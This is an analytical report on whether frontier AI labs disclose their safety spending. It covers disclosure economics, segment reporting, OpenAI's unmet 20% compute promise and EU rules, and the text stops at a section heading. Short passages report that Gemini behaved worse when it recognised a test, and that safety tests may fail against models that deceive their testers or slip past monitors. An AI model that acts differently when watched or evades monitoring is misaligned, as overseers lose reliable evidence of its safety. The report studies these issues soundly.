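Zhu explains in lecture slides on the model that traders can't be sure a silent company is hiding bad news, because its news may be good but not good enough to justify the cost of publishing it. The same reasoning applies to safety budgets. A lab might keep a large one private to protect its research plans, so silence alone doesn't show that the budget is small.

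Whether the cost of disclosure keeps a company silent depends on how uncertain investors are about its value. If investors already knew that every company was worth between $90 million and $100 million, a cost of $5 million would keep them all silent. Alphabet's investors already know what the whole group spends. Learning Google DeepMind's share would probably change their valuation of Alphabet much less than learning the total did, so even modest harm from disclosure could outweigh the benefit. A stand-alone lab has no other large business for investors to rely on, so its silence would leave them much more uncertain.

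Verrecchia assumed that disclosure costs the same whatever the news. This is unlikely to hold for a lab, because rivals would learn more from a surprising allocation than from one they had already guessed. Ronald Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) defined proprietary information broadly, as any information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the company's future cash flows. This would include a figure that helped a competitor or one that led a regulator to impose an expensive rule. The theory can therefore explain why a company stays silent without identifying whom the company wants to keep the information from.

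### How headquarters moves money between units

A parent company that pays for a lab out of its other profits is running what economists call an internal capital market. Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, argued that headquarters, unlike a bank, can take money from one project and give it to another. Brusco and Panunzi (2005) quote him as writing that "headquarters' job is to pick winners and losers in this competition".

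For example, suppose two divisions could each borrow $5 billion on their own. One would earn 5% and the other 20%, so together they would earn $1.25 billion a year. If headquarters gave all $10 billion to the better division, and that division could still earn 20%, the company would earn $2 billion a year, or $750 million more, without raising any more money.

A lab without revenue can do well in such a system because its parent owns whatever it invents and can wait for the benefits to reach other products, whereas a bank would want regular repayments. But headquarters can also quickly move the lab's funding to another unit that looks more promising. Stein's model implies that internal markets may work better when headquarters oversees a small, focused set of projects. Alphabet has to compare frontier models with advertising, cloud contracts and robotaxis, which is much harder.

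Scharfstein and Stein (2000), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, are more pessimistic. In their model, a division manager can spend time on productive work or on improving his prospects elsewhere, for example by giving needless speeches at conferences. The chief executive wants to keep him because output would fall if he left. She has to satisfy this condition:

> cash pay + private benefit of running the division ≥ value of the outside offer

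Suppose two managers each have an outside offer worth 10. The manager of a strong division gets a benefit of 12 from running it, so he will stay without extra pay. The manager of a weak division gets only 6 and needs another 4 to stay. Shareholders would prefer the chief executive to pay him in cash, but she may lose less personally by giving his division a larger investment budget, which also increases his benefit. Weak divisions then receive too much investment at the expense of strong ones, a pattern the two economists call "socialism".

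A lab that earns no revenue isn't necessarily weak in this sense. The model also fits AI researchers less well than ordinary managers, because researchers' outside offers depend heavily on how successful their work has been. Scharfstein and Stein acknowledge that their result holds only if the link between success and outside offers is not too strong. At an AI company, the most successful team may therefore be able to bargain for the most chips. Companies already use compute partly to attract researchers. Zuckerberg, for example, promised recruits more compute per researcher than any rival.

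In a second version of the model, managers hide information or keep their internal accounts needlessly obscure to make themselves harder to replace, a reason for secrecy that has nothing to do with the public. Ozbas (2003) adds that managers exaggerate their projects' expected earnings to win resources, and that the problem gets worse as a company becomes more integrated. A lab's forecasts are especially hard to check when its product may be years away. Headquarters may therefore have only a poor idea of what each unit needs. Ozbas suggests that companies can limit the exaggeration with rigid budgets and central control, which would also leave the lab less free to change direction.

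### What happened when companies had to report more

The United States adopted its present approach to segment reporting in 1997, which let economists see what companies had been hiding. The earlier rule required companies to divide their business by industry, and many defined an industry so broadly that they could report everything as one segment. IBM went from reporting one segment to reporting seven after the change.

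Berger and Hann (2003), in *The Impact of SFAS No. 131 on Information and Monitoring*, hand-collected the figures that 2,999 companies had restated under the new rule for the last year of the old one, and compared them with the original figures. Both sets described the same companies in the same year, so any difference came from the reporting rather than the business. The share of companies reporting more than one segment rose from 22% under the old rule to 40% under the new one, while less than 2% of companies reported fewer segments than before.

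Stock analysts already knew some of the new information, but their earnings forecasts still became more accurate once companies published it. Share prices hadn't fully reflected the information before then. There was some evidence that investors had been less aware of information pointing to lower earnings or revenue than of information pointing to higher earnings or revenue.

Companies with several businesses often sell for less on the stock market than comparable separate companies would, a gap known as the diversification discount. Berger and Hann studied companies that had reported a single segment until a new reporting rule revealed that they had several. These companies' discount was small before the change and afterwards rose slightly above the average for companies that had reported several segments all along. The more the rule increased the transfers between segments that a company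 had to report, the more the company cut its actual transfers in the year before its first report under the rule.

This is the best evidence here that some companies keep allocations private because shareholders might object. It also shows how disclosure could affect a lab inside a larger company. If investors saw exactly how much of Alphabet's other profits went to Google DeepMind, they might press Alphabet to reduce the amount. That might stop wasteful spending, but it might also stop useful research whose benefits are far off, including safety work that investors saw only as a cost.

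The discount is a less certain sign of waste. Villalonga (2004), in *Diversification Discount or Premium*, used census records to divide companies into more consistent business units than their published segments. She found a premium in a sample that had shown a discount when measured by segment. A fall in share price after disclosure may therefore show that investors disliked what they learned, but it doesn't prove that headquarters spent the money badly.

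The profits of a hidden business can help show whether a company is hiding it from competitors or from shareholders. A company worried about competitors would want to hide a very profitable business, which might attract imitators, while managers worried about shareholders would want to hide one with low profits. Berger and Hann found in 2007 that companies with likely conflicts between managers and shareholders tended to hide segments with unusually low profits. Their evidence for the competitive motive was mixed. The test is hard to apply to an AI lab that sells nothing, because its reported profit would be low whether or not its research was valuable.

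In *Discretionary Disclosure in Financial Reporting*, a 2009 working paper, Bens, Berger and Monahan used confidential US Census Bureau data on individual plants to see what companies had chosen not to report separately. They grouped each company's plants by detailed industry code and checked whether the company reported each group as its own segment or merged it into a larger one.

Companies were more likely to merge a group when the rules gave them more discretion, and when disclosing the group would have exposed them to more competition or conflict with shareholders. Both motives mattered at companies that reported several segments, as Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft do. At companies reporting only one segment, the researchers found no evidence that managers were trying to avoid shareholder scrutiny. A shared data centre is harder to assign to an industry than a factory is, so AI companies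 may have even more discretion than the companies in the study.

Companies sometimes disclose contested spending. Meta reports the losses of Reality Labs separately, and shareholders have used the figures. In October 2022 the investor Brad Gerstner published an open letter urging Meta to limit its spending on the metaverse, the virtual world that Reality Labs was building, to $5 billion a year. Meta kept spending far more than that. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so publishing an unpopular figure posed little risk to him, but Meta's managers may also have learned not to give critics a similar figure for its AI lab.

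### Research that is missing from the accounts

Some companies leave research spending out of their accounts altogether. In *Missing R&D*, Koh and Reeb (2015) used patents to check whether companies that gave no figure for research and development really did none. They found that 10.5% of these companies had filed for and received patents, 14 times the rate among companies that reported spending exactly zero, which implies a rate of about 0.75% for the latter group.

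The patenting companies with no stated research budget had patent filings similar to those of all but the most active 5% to 10% of companies that did report research spending. They also became more likely to report a research figure after they had to change auditor for reasons outside their control. A new auditor is unlikely to make a company start doing research, so the change suggests that some of these companies were already doing research and that their failure to report it was partly a matter of accounting judgement.

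*Deleting Unreported Innovation* (Koh, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers can reach biased results if they either drop companies without visible innovation or count them as zeros. The finding applies only indirectly to Alphabet or Meta, which publish large research totals but leave out the lab's share. Still, anyone building a table of labs' spending should leave "safety spending" blank when a lab doesn't disclose it. If an analyst enters zero, a lab that spends heavily in private will look worse than one that publishes a token amount.

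### When there is no single correct figure

A company might have no secret figure to reveal, because several methods of dividing a shared cost can be equally reasonable. For example, suppose a lab and a cloud business share a data centre that costs $10 billion a year, and the lab uses 60% of the machine time. Separate data centres would have cost $8 billion a year for the lab and $7 billion for the cloud business. Sharing is cheaper because the two can use the machines at different times.

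| Method | Lab's annual cost, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Share of machine time | 6 |
| What the lab would pay for its own data centre | 8 |
| What the lab adds to the cost of the cloud's data centre | 3 |

All three figures are valid, but they measure slightly different things. The same difficulty arises with staff. An engineer who makes Google's chips run faster helps Gemini, Search and cloud customers at once, and no timesheet could show exactly how much each benefited.

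Critics of the 1997 segment rule worried about this discretion. Berger and Hann explain that the rule lets a company charge depreciation to a segment without assigning it the depreciating assets, and that allocations need only be "reasonable". The earlier rule required companies to assign operating expenses to segments even when they couldn't trace them directly. If that requirement still applied, Alphabet might have to divide its central AI research among Google Services, Google Cloud and Other Bets. Its segment profits would then be more complete, but the line for unallocated costs, which now gives outsiders a rough idea of the research cost, would shrink or disappear.

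Companies can also stay silent more easily when outsiders doubt whether a figure exists. Dye in 1985, and Jung and Kwon in 1988, studied cases where investors don't know whether managers have the information. Suppose the value is again between zero and $100 million, disclosure is free, and there is an even chance that managers don't know the value. Managers who know it is below about $41 million will then stay silent, because investors can't distinguish them from managers who don't know it. Similarly, outsiders can infer less from the absence of a figure for the compute Alphabet's lab uses if they are unsure whether Alphabet calculates one.

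Even so, the difficulty of measuring allocations is a weak reason to publish nothing. Accounts already depend on conventions, such as how many years a server will last, and companies explain the method they used. Anthropic also shares compute across uses, yet it has published a figure for serving customers. A company could also avoid some of the problem by reporting chip-hours instead of money, since chip-hours don't depend on an internal price.

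Companies have a tax reason to be careful about disclosing internal prices. Tax authorities could question a published management figure that differed from the one used for tax, though they can ask for the underlying documents anyway. Tax concerns explain secrecy about internal bills better than secrecy about quantities such as chip-hours.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations lead to different expectations about what a company will do as its figures age, its results change or regulators ask for information.

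| Reason for silence | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals would benefit | The company releases old figures, or gives current ones to a regulator in confidence | It refuses to release figures that are several years old |
| Shareholders might object | It publishes more in good years than in bad ones, or cuts the spending before it has to report it | It reports just as fully when the lab is behind |
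| There is no meaningful figure | Internal reports give conflicting figures or none | Top managers regularly use one figure to set budgets |

Most of this evidence is private, but the public part casts some doubt on the last explanation in Alphabet's case. The company charges infrastructure costs to its shared AI research, so it must have a method of calculating them. Its finance chief has also said roughly how much compute goes to Google Cloud. These facts don't show that Alphabet has one agreed figure for the whole lab, but it evidently has some of the numbers needed to calculate one.

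None of these tests is conclusive. A company might refuse to publish a harmless old figure because investors would then expect a new one every year. DeepMind's directors have said they withheld a breakdown of turnover because disclosing it would cause serious harm, but they did not have to prove it.

SpaceX's separate AI figures show that a parent company can prepare accounts for a business containing a frontier lab. Outsiders can't tell whether publishing them did any harm, because they don't know what rivals learned or how SpaceX's plans changed as a result. SpaceX also had unusually strong reasons to publish, because its AI business qualified as a segment and investors deciding whether to buy shares in the new listing needed a way to value it. Alphabet would gain less from publishing comparable figures for Google DeepMind, even if the harm were the same.

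### The case for secrecy and some ways around it

A company could argue that disclosing how it allocates compute would reveal much of its strategy. A sudden shift from training to serving users could reveal that a product was about to launch, while a large increase in experiments could suggest that a new research method was working. Chip suppliers could use the figures to judge how badly the company needed their next delivery and raise their prices. Cloud customers might worry if they saw how much capacity went to the lab, and teams inside the company could use the figures in arguments over budgets.

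The company could add that if it published its figures, private rivals such as ByteDance would learn from them without publishing their own. It could also argue that headquarters would be slower to move chips if it had to explain every change publicly, and that listing which buildings held the most important training runs would help spies and saboteurs.

These arguments are strongest against publishing detailed, current figures. A single annual total for a lab wouldn't identify any building or research method. Rivals can already read Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's compute, and they probably know more from hiring its former staff. They would still learn something from an exact total, because that estimate is so uncertain. But a total would be less useful to the public than detailed figures, because it wouldn't separate research from serving users or show how much went to safety.

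Delaying publication would protect more of the detail. OpenAI's split between research and serving users changed so quickly that a rival that learned the 2024 figures two years later would know little about its current plans. Researchers could still use old figures to check past estimates and see whether a lab had kept its promises. But old figures would be little help to anyone who needed to know, before a lab's next release, whether it was neglecting safety.

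A company could also give current figures in confidence to a public body. For example, the study of American plants by Bens, Berger and Monahan used detailed data that companies had given the Census Bureau, and approved researchers published general findings without exposing any individual company. This would be harder with AI because there are so few frontier labs. If an agency published the combined safety spending of three of them, each could subtract its own figure and learn the total for the other two. The agency might therefore have to keep most of the numbers private, and the public would have to trust its judgement of them.

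## What can be known from outside about safety spending

No frontier lab inside a larger company appears to publish what it spends on safety, so outsiders rely on proxies such as the size of a safety team or the number of papers it writes. Two stand-alone labs have given percentages for compute. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of a particular stock of computing power to safety, and Anthropic reported in 2026 that about 6% of its research compute went to safety work. These percentages measure different things, and a similar figure from Google DeepMind or xAI would mean little unless the lab explained what it had counted.

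### What counts as safety

Almost anyone would count alignment research and dangerous-capability tests as safety spending. Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers intend. Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

People disagree much more about whether the rest counts as safety spending. Security staff stop thieves from copying a powerful model, but banks and retailers employ security staff too. Content moderation protects users from abuse and the company from lawsuits. Training a model to follow instructions makes harmful mistakes less likely and also makes the model worth paying for.

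Suppose an invented lab spends $10 billion a year, including these amounts:

| Type of work | Cost, $ million | Running total, $ million | Running total as a share of all spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 100 | 100 | 1% |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 100 | 200 | 2% |
| Detecting and blocking misuse | 300 | 500 | 5% |
| Content moderation | 300 | 800 | 8% |
| Security | 500 | 1,300 | 13% |
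| Training models to follow instructions | 700 | 2,000 | 20% |

The lab could truthfully say that it spends 1%, 5% or 20% of its budget on safety.

Anthropic measured its own compute and found that about 6% of what it used for research and development went to safety during a sample week in July 2026, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research carried out by AI, the share was 12%. Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, so counting it as safety work would have given higher figures. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also acknowledged that compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips.

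The 6% excludes the compute Anthropic uses to serve customers. If research takes about two-thirds of the company's compute, as Tom's Hardware estimated for the first half of 2026, safety's share of the total is closer to 4%. Press coverage made the definition even less clear. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* described the 6% to 12% as going to "safety monitoring", but Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute as separate measurements.

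Monitoring can be expensive. In August 2026 OpenAI was running a new monitoring system for its riskiest work, which added about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covered, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If that work used a tenth of the lab's compute, the system would add 2% to the lab's compute bill. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists monitoring, alongside alignment and containment, among the safeguards OpenAI was strengthening. OpenAI could therefore reasonably count the cost as safety spending, but this 20% is unrelated to the 20% it promised in 2023.

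### Counting staff

Google DeepMind's most useful staffing figure comes from a web forum. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) described the lab's main team working on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. When a reader asked how many people this involved, the team answered that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one draws the boundaries. The count left out people who worked on the safety of current products. The team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by a further 37% so far in 2024, so it had almost doubled in less than two years.

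The team's next major update, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), gives no headcount. According to the update, the team did much of the work itself when the lab published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks. Since then, "a huge number of teams across Google" have taken on parts of that work. The team also works closely with Gemini's developers to get its methods into released models.

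A count of the original team would therefore miss more of the safety work now than in 2024. This doesn't prove that Google spends more on safety, because a team may contribute only a few hours a month. A parent company with many product and security teams can spread safety work more widely than a small stand-alone lab can, so headcount may understate that work more at an embedded lab.

Headcount also leaves out the cost of chips. In a recruitment post, Google DeepMind's safety team said it was small relative to Google but had access to "substantial amounts of compute". If 40 researchers cost $1 million each a year and kept 10,000 H100-equivalent chips running at $1 per chip per hour, the chips would cost about $88 million a year, more than twice as much as the researchers.

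In 2026, Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The firm used a broad definition that included people on temporary safety fellowships, participants in bug bounties (which reward outsiders for finding flaws) and people with generic job titles such as "member of technical staff". It probably still missed some safety staff because it had only public data.

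Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all said Glass.ai's estimate of their safety staff was too low, but none gave a better one. Anthropic said the count of 119 "materially understates" the number of its staff whose daily work is reducing risks from advanced AI. xAI did not reply. On this evidence, labs inside large companies and stand-alone labs are about equally secretive about the size of their safety staff.

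### Counting papers

Papers are easier to count than staff because labs publish them. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), by Delaney, Guest and Williams of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reviews papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorts 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse into nine kinds of research. The result shows which subjects the companies chose to publish on, but not how many people or chips each paper required.

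The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, counted safety research much more broadly. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* (2024) found about 30,000 safety papers worldwide between 2017 and 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research. The count is useful for seeing how the field is growing, but it is a poor guide to any company's budget, since university researchers write many of the papers and a theoretical paper can cost a tiny fraction of what an experiment on a frontier model does.

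A lab's publication policy can also distort the count. Shah and Farquhar say that Google DeepMind does not publish most of its work on developing safeguards. Its group studying oversight of very capable AI had spent most of its effort on experiments in which AI systems debate each other, but had not yet published them. But the wider safety team had advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years. Depending on how it treats joint authorship, a count could credit Google DeepMind with papers that other organisations largely paid for.

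Papers are also harder to attribute to a lab inside a large company. Authors at Google may work for Google DeepMind, another research group or a product team, so anyone counting the lab's papers has to decide which ones to include. OpenAI and Anthropic don't pose this problem. The think tank's comparison covers only one lab inside a large company, so it can't show whether having a parent company leads to more or less safety research.

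### Grades and announced staff moves

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and Alibaba received grades in the D range, as did DeepSeek and Z.ai, two Chinese developers without a large operating parent. Grades differed more among the labs inside large companies than between Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which suggests that ownership explains little of the variation.

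Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire for that edition, while Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The questionnaire has covered safety teams and subjects such as whistleblowing and outside testing. But the six graded areas are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. None of them measures a budget or a share of compute. A company can earn a better grade by publishing a policy, however much it spends on carrying it out.

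Companies also sometimes announce that they have moved staff. In August 2026 Anthropic said it was shifting about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Counting them would more than double the number of people Glass.ai had found in all of Anthropic's safety work. But reliability work mostly keeps a service running for customers, and a transfer may last only a few months. Meta publicly hired the Virtue AI team in June and parted with it about four months later. Such announcements show that a company has responded to a problem, but they are less useful for estimating a yearly budget, because companies have little reason to announce when the engineers return to their old work.

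### OpenAI's 20% promise

OpenAI made the best-known numerical promise on safety spending on 5 July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A new team called Superalignment would do the work, led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Leike said 20% of compute was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

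The words "secured to date" tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had lined up by July 2023, so the amount would not grow as the company bought more. The timing was unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team who said nobody had explained whether the team would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the last year.

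These readings give very different results when a lab is growing fast. The table below shows what share of its compute a hypothetical lab would use for safety each year if its total compute tripled annually. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute more than tripled in 2025.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original compute every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
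| 5% of the original compute every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 2% for three years, then 14% | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Even on the most generous reading, safety would receive less than 1% of the lab's compute by the fourth year. Someone who saw only the headline figure of 20% would probably expect far more.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Kahn spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, all of whom said it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team had a regular allocation, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews. According to these sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the requests. Bob McGrew, vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was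 among those involved in the decisions.

The team still did some research, including a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and lost his influence once Altman returned. But another said the team had been short of compute from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

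The sources were anonymous and may have been unhappy with the company, but Leike had already complained publicly about a lack of compute. Their accounts are good evidence that the team received much less than its members expected, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the promise as written, because OpenAI said in the announcement that it expected "many teams to contribute". The company then moved the team's researchers into its wider research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw a possible case for this but acknowledged that critics had good reason to be sceptical. The move left no single team whose budget an outsider could compare with the promise.

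Five US senators then asked OpenAI, in Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*, what steps it was taking to provide the 20% or, if it was not going to, what percentage it was dedicating to safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July 2024 that OpenAI would keep its promise over several years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). He wrote in the letter that the commitment had always applied to safety work throughout the company, not to one team. Altman wrote the next day that it meant at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*.

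The original announcement partly supports OpenAI, since it never reserved all the compute for the Superalignment team. But OpenAI did reserve the compute for aligning superintelligence, and it described the team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. The promise is much easier to keep if the company now counts all safety work. Neither Kwon, in his answer to the senators' question, nor Altman, in his post, said how much compute OpenAI had used for safety so far. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the literal terms by providing most of the compute near the end.

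### Whether a parent would have hidden the shortfall

Outsiders learned about the shortfall from several people who talked to a journalist, not from OpenAI's accounts. Some of them feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. At the time, OpenAI's leaving agreements allowed it to take back shares from former employees who criticised it. The shortfall could come to light because OpenAI had published a number and given the work to a named team, whose members knew when managers refused them chips.

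A safety team at Google DeepMind would also know if managers refused its requests, and Google's employees talk to journalists too. The lab's total computing power would be much harder to establish. OpenAI rented nearly all its compute, so its senior staff could add up the contracts and work out 20% of the total. Google DeepMind shares machines with Search and Google Cloud, so its staff would first need to know how much of the shared computing power counted as the lab's. Google could also blame a refusal on a customer's contract or a late data centre, and the team would have little way to check.

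A shortfall against a promised percentage would therefore be easier to hide, or at least to dispute, inside a parent company. A promise of a fixed number of chip-hours would avoid much of this difficulty, because the team could check what it received against that number without knowing anything about the rest of the company. No lab inside a larger company appears to have publicly made either kind of promise.

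### Proposals for a fixed share

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

The target of a third is more than five times Anthropic's 6%, though the target is a share of a budget and Anthropic's figure is a share of compute. Whether a lab meets the target also depends on what counts as safety spending. If the invented lab spent $5 billion of its $10 billion on research and development, the $2 billion that covers everything in the first table would be 40% of that, which exceeds the target, but alignment research alone would be only 2%.

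In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the pseudonymous forum writer ptd (2026) proposes that 25% of compute go to safety once AI reaches 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, scores 169 on the index, which combines results from many tests. The 25% is based on nuclear power plants, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of capital costs. This is a weak basis for the number because engineers know fairly well what a containment building does, but nobody knows how much a given amount of alignment research will improve safety. The writer calls the figure "obviously, not enough" and values it mainly as a precedent for stricter limits.

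Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks where extra compute for safety research should come from. In his economic model, a lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking compute from customers leaves the pace of AI development unchanged. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but the world spends longer at each level of risk and customers wait longer for better models. Taking it from customers sacrifices less when they would benefit enough from frontier AI development finishing sooner.

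In Gan's main calculation, shifting compute from customers to safety research, with the most shifted early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. These figures depend on his assumptions about how well safety research works, so they are not forecasts. A more useful finding is that committing to a constant share before anyone knows how effective the research will be has little downside in the model, unless safety work also advances capability. Anthropic needs a rule for work that does both, which suggests that such work is common.

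Any minimum share gives a company a reason to relabel its work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the chip-hours behind every task, classify each task as capability work or something else, and publish the totals. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, the error would be tolerable when measuring capability research, which takes 66% of compute in their example of a lab under no restrictions, but it would be as large as the whole safety share Anthropic reported.

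Their scheme also shows that limiting capability research is different from funding safety. In their example of a lab that has slowed down, capability research falls to 20% of compute, while serving customers takes 51%. The remaining 29% covers everything else, including safety.

### Spending and results

The main objection to all these measures is that spending is an input, and a lab can spend a great deal without making its models safer. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts. They got mostly negative results when they tried it on practical tasks, and moved most of their effort elsewhere. The work taught the field something, but it would have looked the same in a budget if it had succeeded.

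Cheap safety work can also matter a lot. According to Mint, one person was the main author of the long set of guidelines that Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behaviour. If engineers found a way to monitor AI agents equally well with half the compute, safety spending would fall but the agents would be no less safe. A company trying to spend a fixed percentage on safety would have little reason to look for such savings.

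People who want spending figures can reply that chips are scarce, so a company's allocation shows what it was willing to give up. OpenAI publicly called alignment vital, but its refusals of flex requests suggested that it thought other uses mattered more. Spending figures are also needed to check promises about spending, since no test of OpenAI's models could show whether the company provided 20% of its 2023 compute. Spending can also give an earlier warning than results, because a lab that cuts its safety staff will still benefit for a while from their earlier work.

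Results are also hard to measure. Shah and Farquhar think it is very difficult to design alignment tests that would still work on a model trying to deceive its testers. They also found that Gemini could behave worse when it recognised a test, in this case because it treated the exercise as a test of strategy. Test results can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is in normal use. The absence of a disaster is also weak evidence of safety, since a careless lab may have been lucky.

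Even so, there is a good case for judging labs mainly by results. The public cares whether AI systems cause harm, not how much a company spent trying to prevent it. Outside testers need access to the model but not to Alphabet's internal accounts, which avoids the problem of shared data centres. They can also run the same tests on Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's models, whereas the companies' spending figures might never be comparable.

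Results are still hard to interpret without context. Anthropic reported that its monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 decisions by its research and engineering agents in August 2026. That could mean the agents rarely tried anything dangerous, or that the system missed most of their dangerous actions. Knowing how much Anthropic spent on the system wouldn't show which is true, but evidence that the company had cut the spending just before the rate fell would make the second explanation more likely.

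## What laws and voluntary commitments require companies to reveal, and to whom

None of the laws, codes and accords discussed here requires a frontier lab to publish its safety budget. European rules come closest to dealing with resources, since companies that have signed the EU's code must give their risk staff enough people, money and compute, and a regulator can ask for evidence that they did. California already makes large labs publish their safety policies, and New York and Illinois will do so in 2027 and 2028. Illinois will also require independent auditors to check whether labs comply.

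### The European Union

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts its duties on a model's provider, the organisation that develops a model and places it on the market under its own name. A provider must record how much computing power it used to train the model and how much energy the model consumes, at least as an estimate. It must give these records to the AI Office (the European Commission's AI regulator) or national authorities on request, but it doesn't have to publish them.

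The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, offers a standard way to comply. Its transparency chapter includes a form that covers training compute and the energy used to train and run the model, according to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The form deals with one model at a time and has no heading for compute used in safety work. The AI Office could therefore learn how much compute went into a version of Gemini without learning how much Google DeepMind used in total.

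The safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, goes further on resources. It applies to the most capable models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of them. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵, passes that threshold. Company management must oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and compute to the people responsible for managing severe risks. Teams that test models must have "adequate compute budgets", enough to run long tests and repeat them, and in most cases at least 20 business days for testing. Outside evaluators must also get adequate resources.

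The chapter sets no minimum level of resources, requiring only that they be "appropriate for the systemic risks". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. A company that accepts more risk could therefore argue that it needs a smaller safety team.

The AI Office receives a report on each model, without commercial redactions, normally by the day the model is released. It can also ask for records of a company's key decisions on managing risk, which could include a decision to take chips away from a safety team. The public gets only summaries of the company's safety framework and model reports. The company may first remove sensitive commercial information from these summaries, and it doesn't have to publish a budget.

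Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules (European Commission, 2025). Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act applies to every provider that sells in the EU, so Meta must still record its training compute, but it hasn't accepted the Code's rules on resources for risk staff.

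Google signed as a company, so the duty to oversee safety resources extends to managers who also control the machines that Search and Google Cloud use. This should make it harder for Google to say that its AI lab doesn't know how the parent company divides its chips. xAI signed before it became part of SpaceX, so it is less clear whether xAI's managers or SpaceX's board must now oversee its safety resources.

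The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission counted all of Alphabet's 2025 revenue, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion. The Act doesn't oblige the Commission to announce its requests for information, so outsiders may never learn whether it has asked a lab about its safety resources.

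### California and New York

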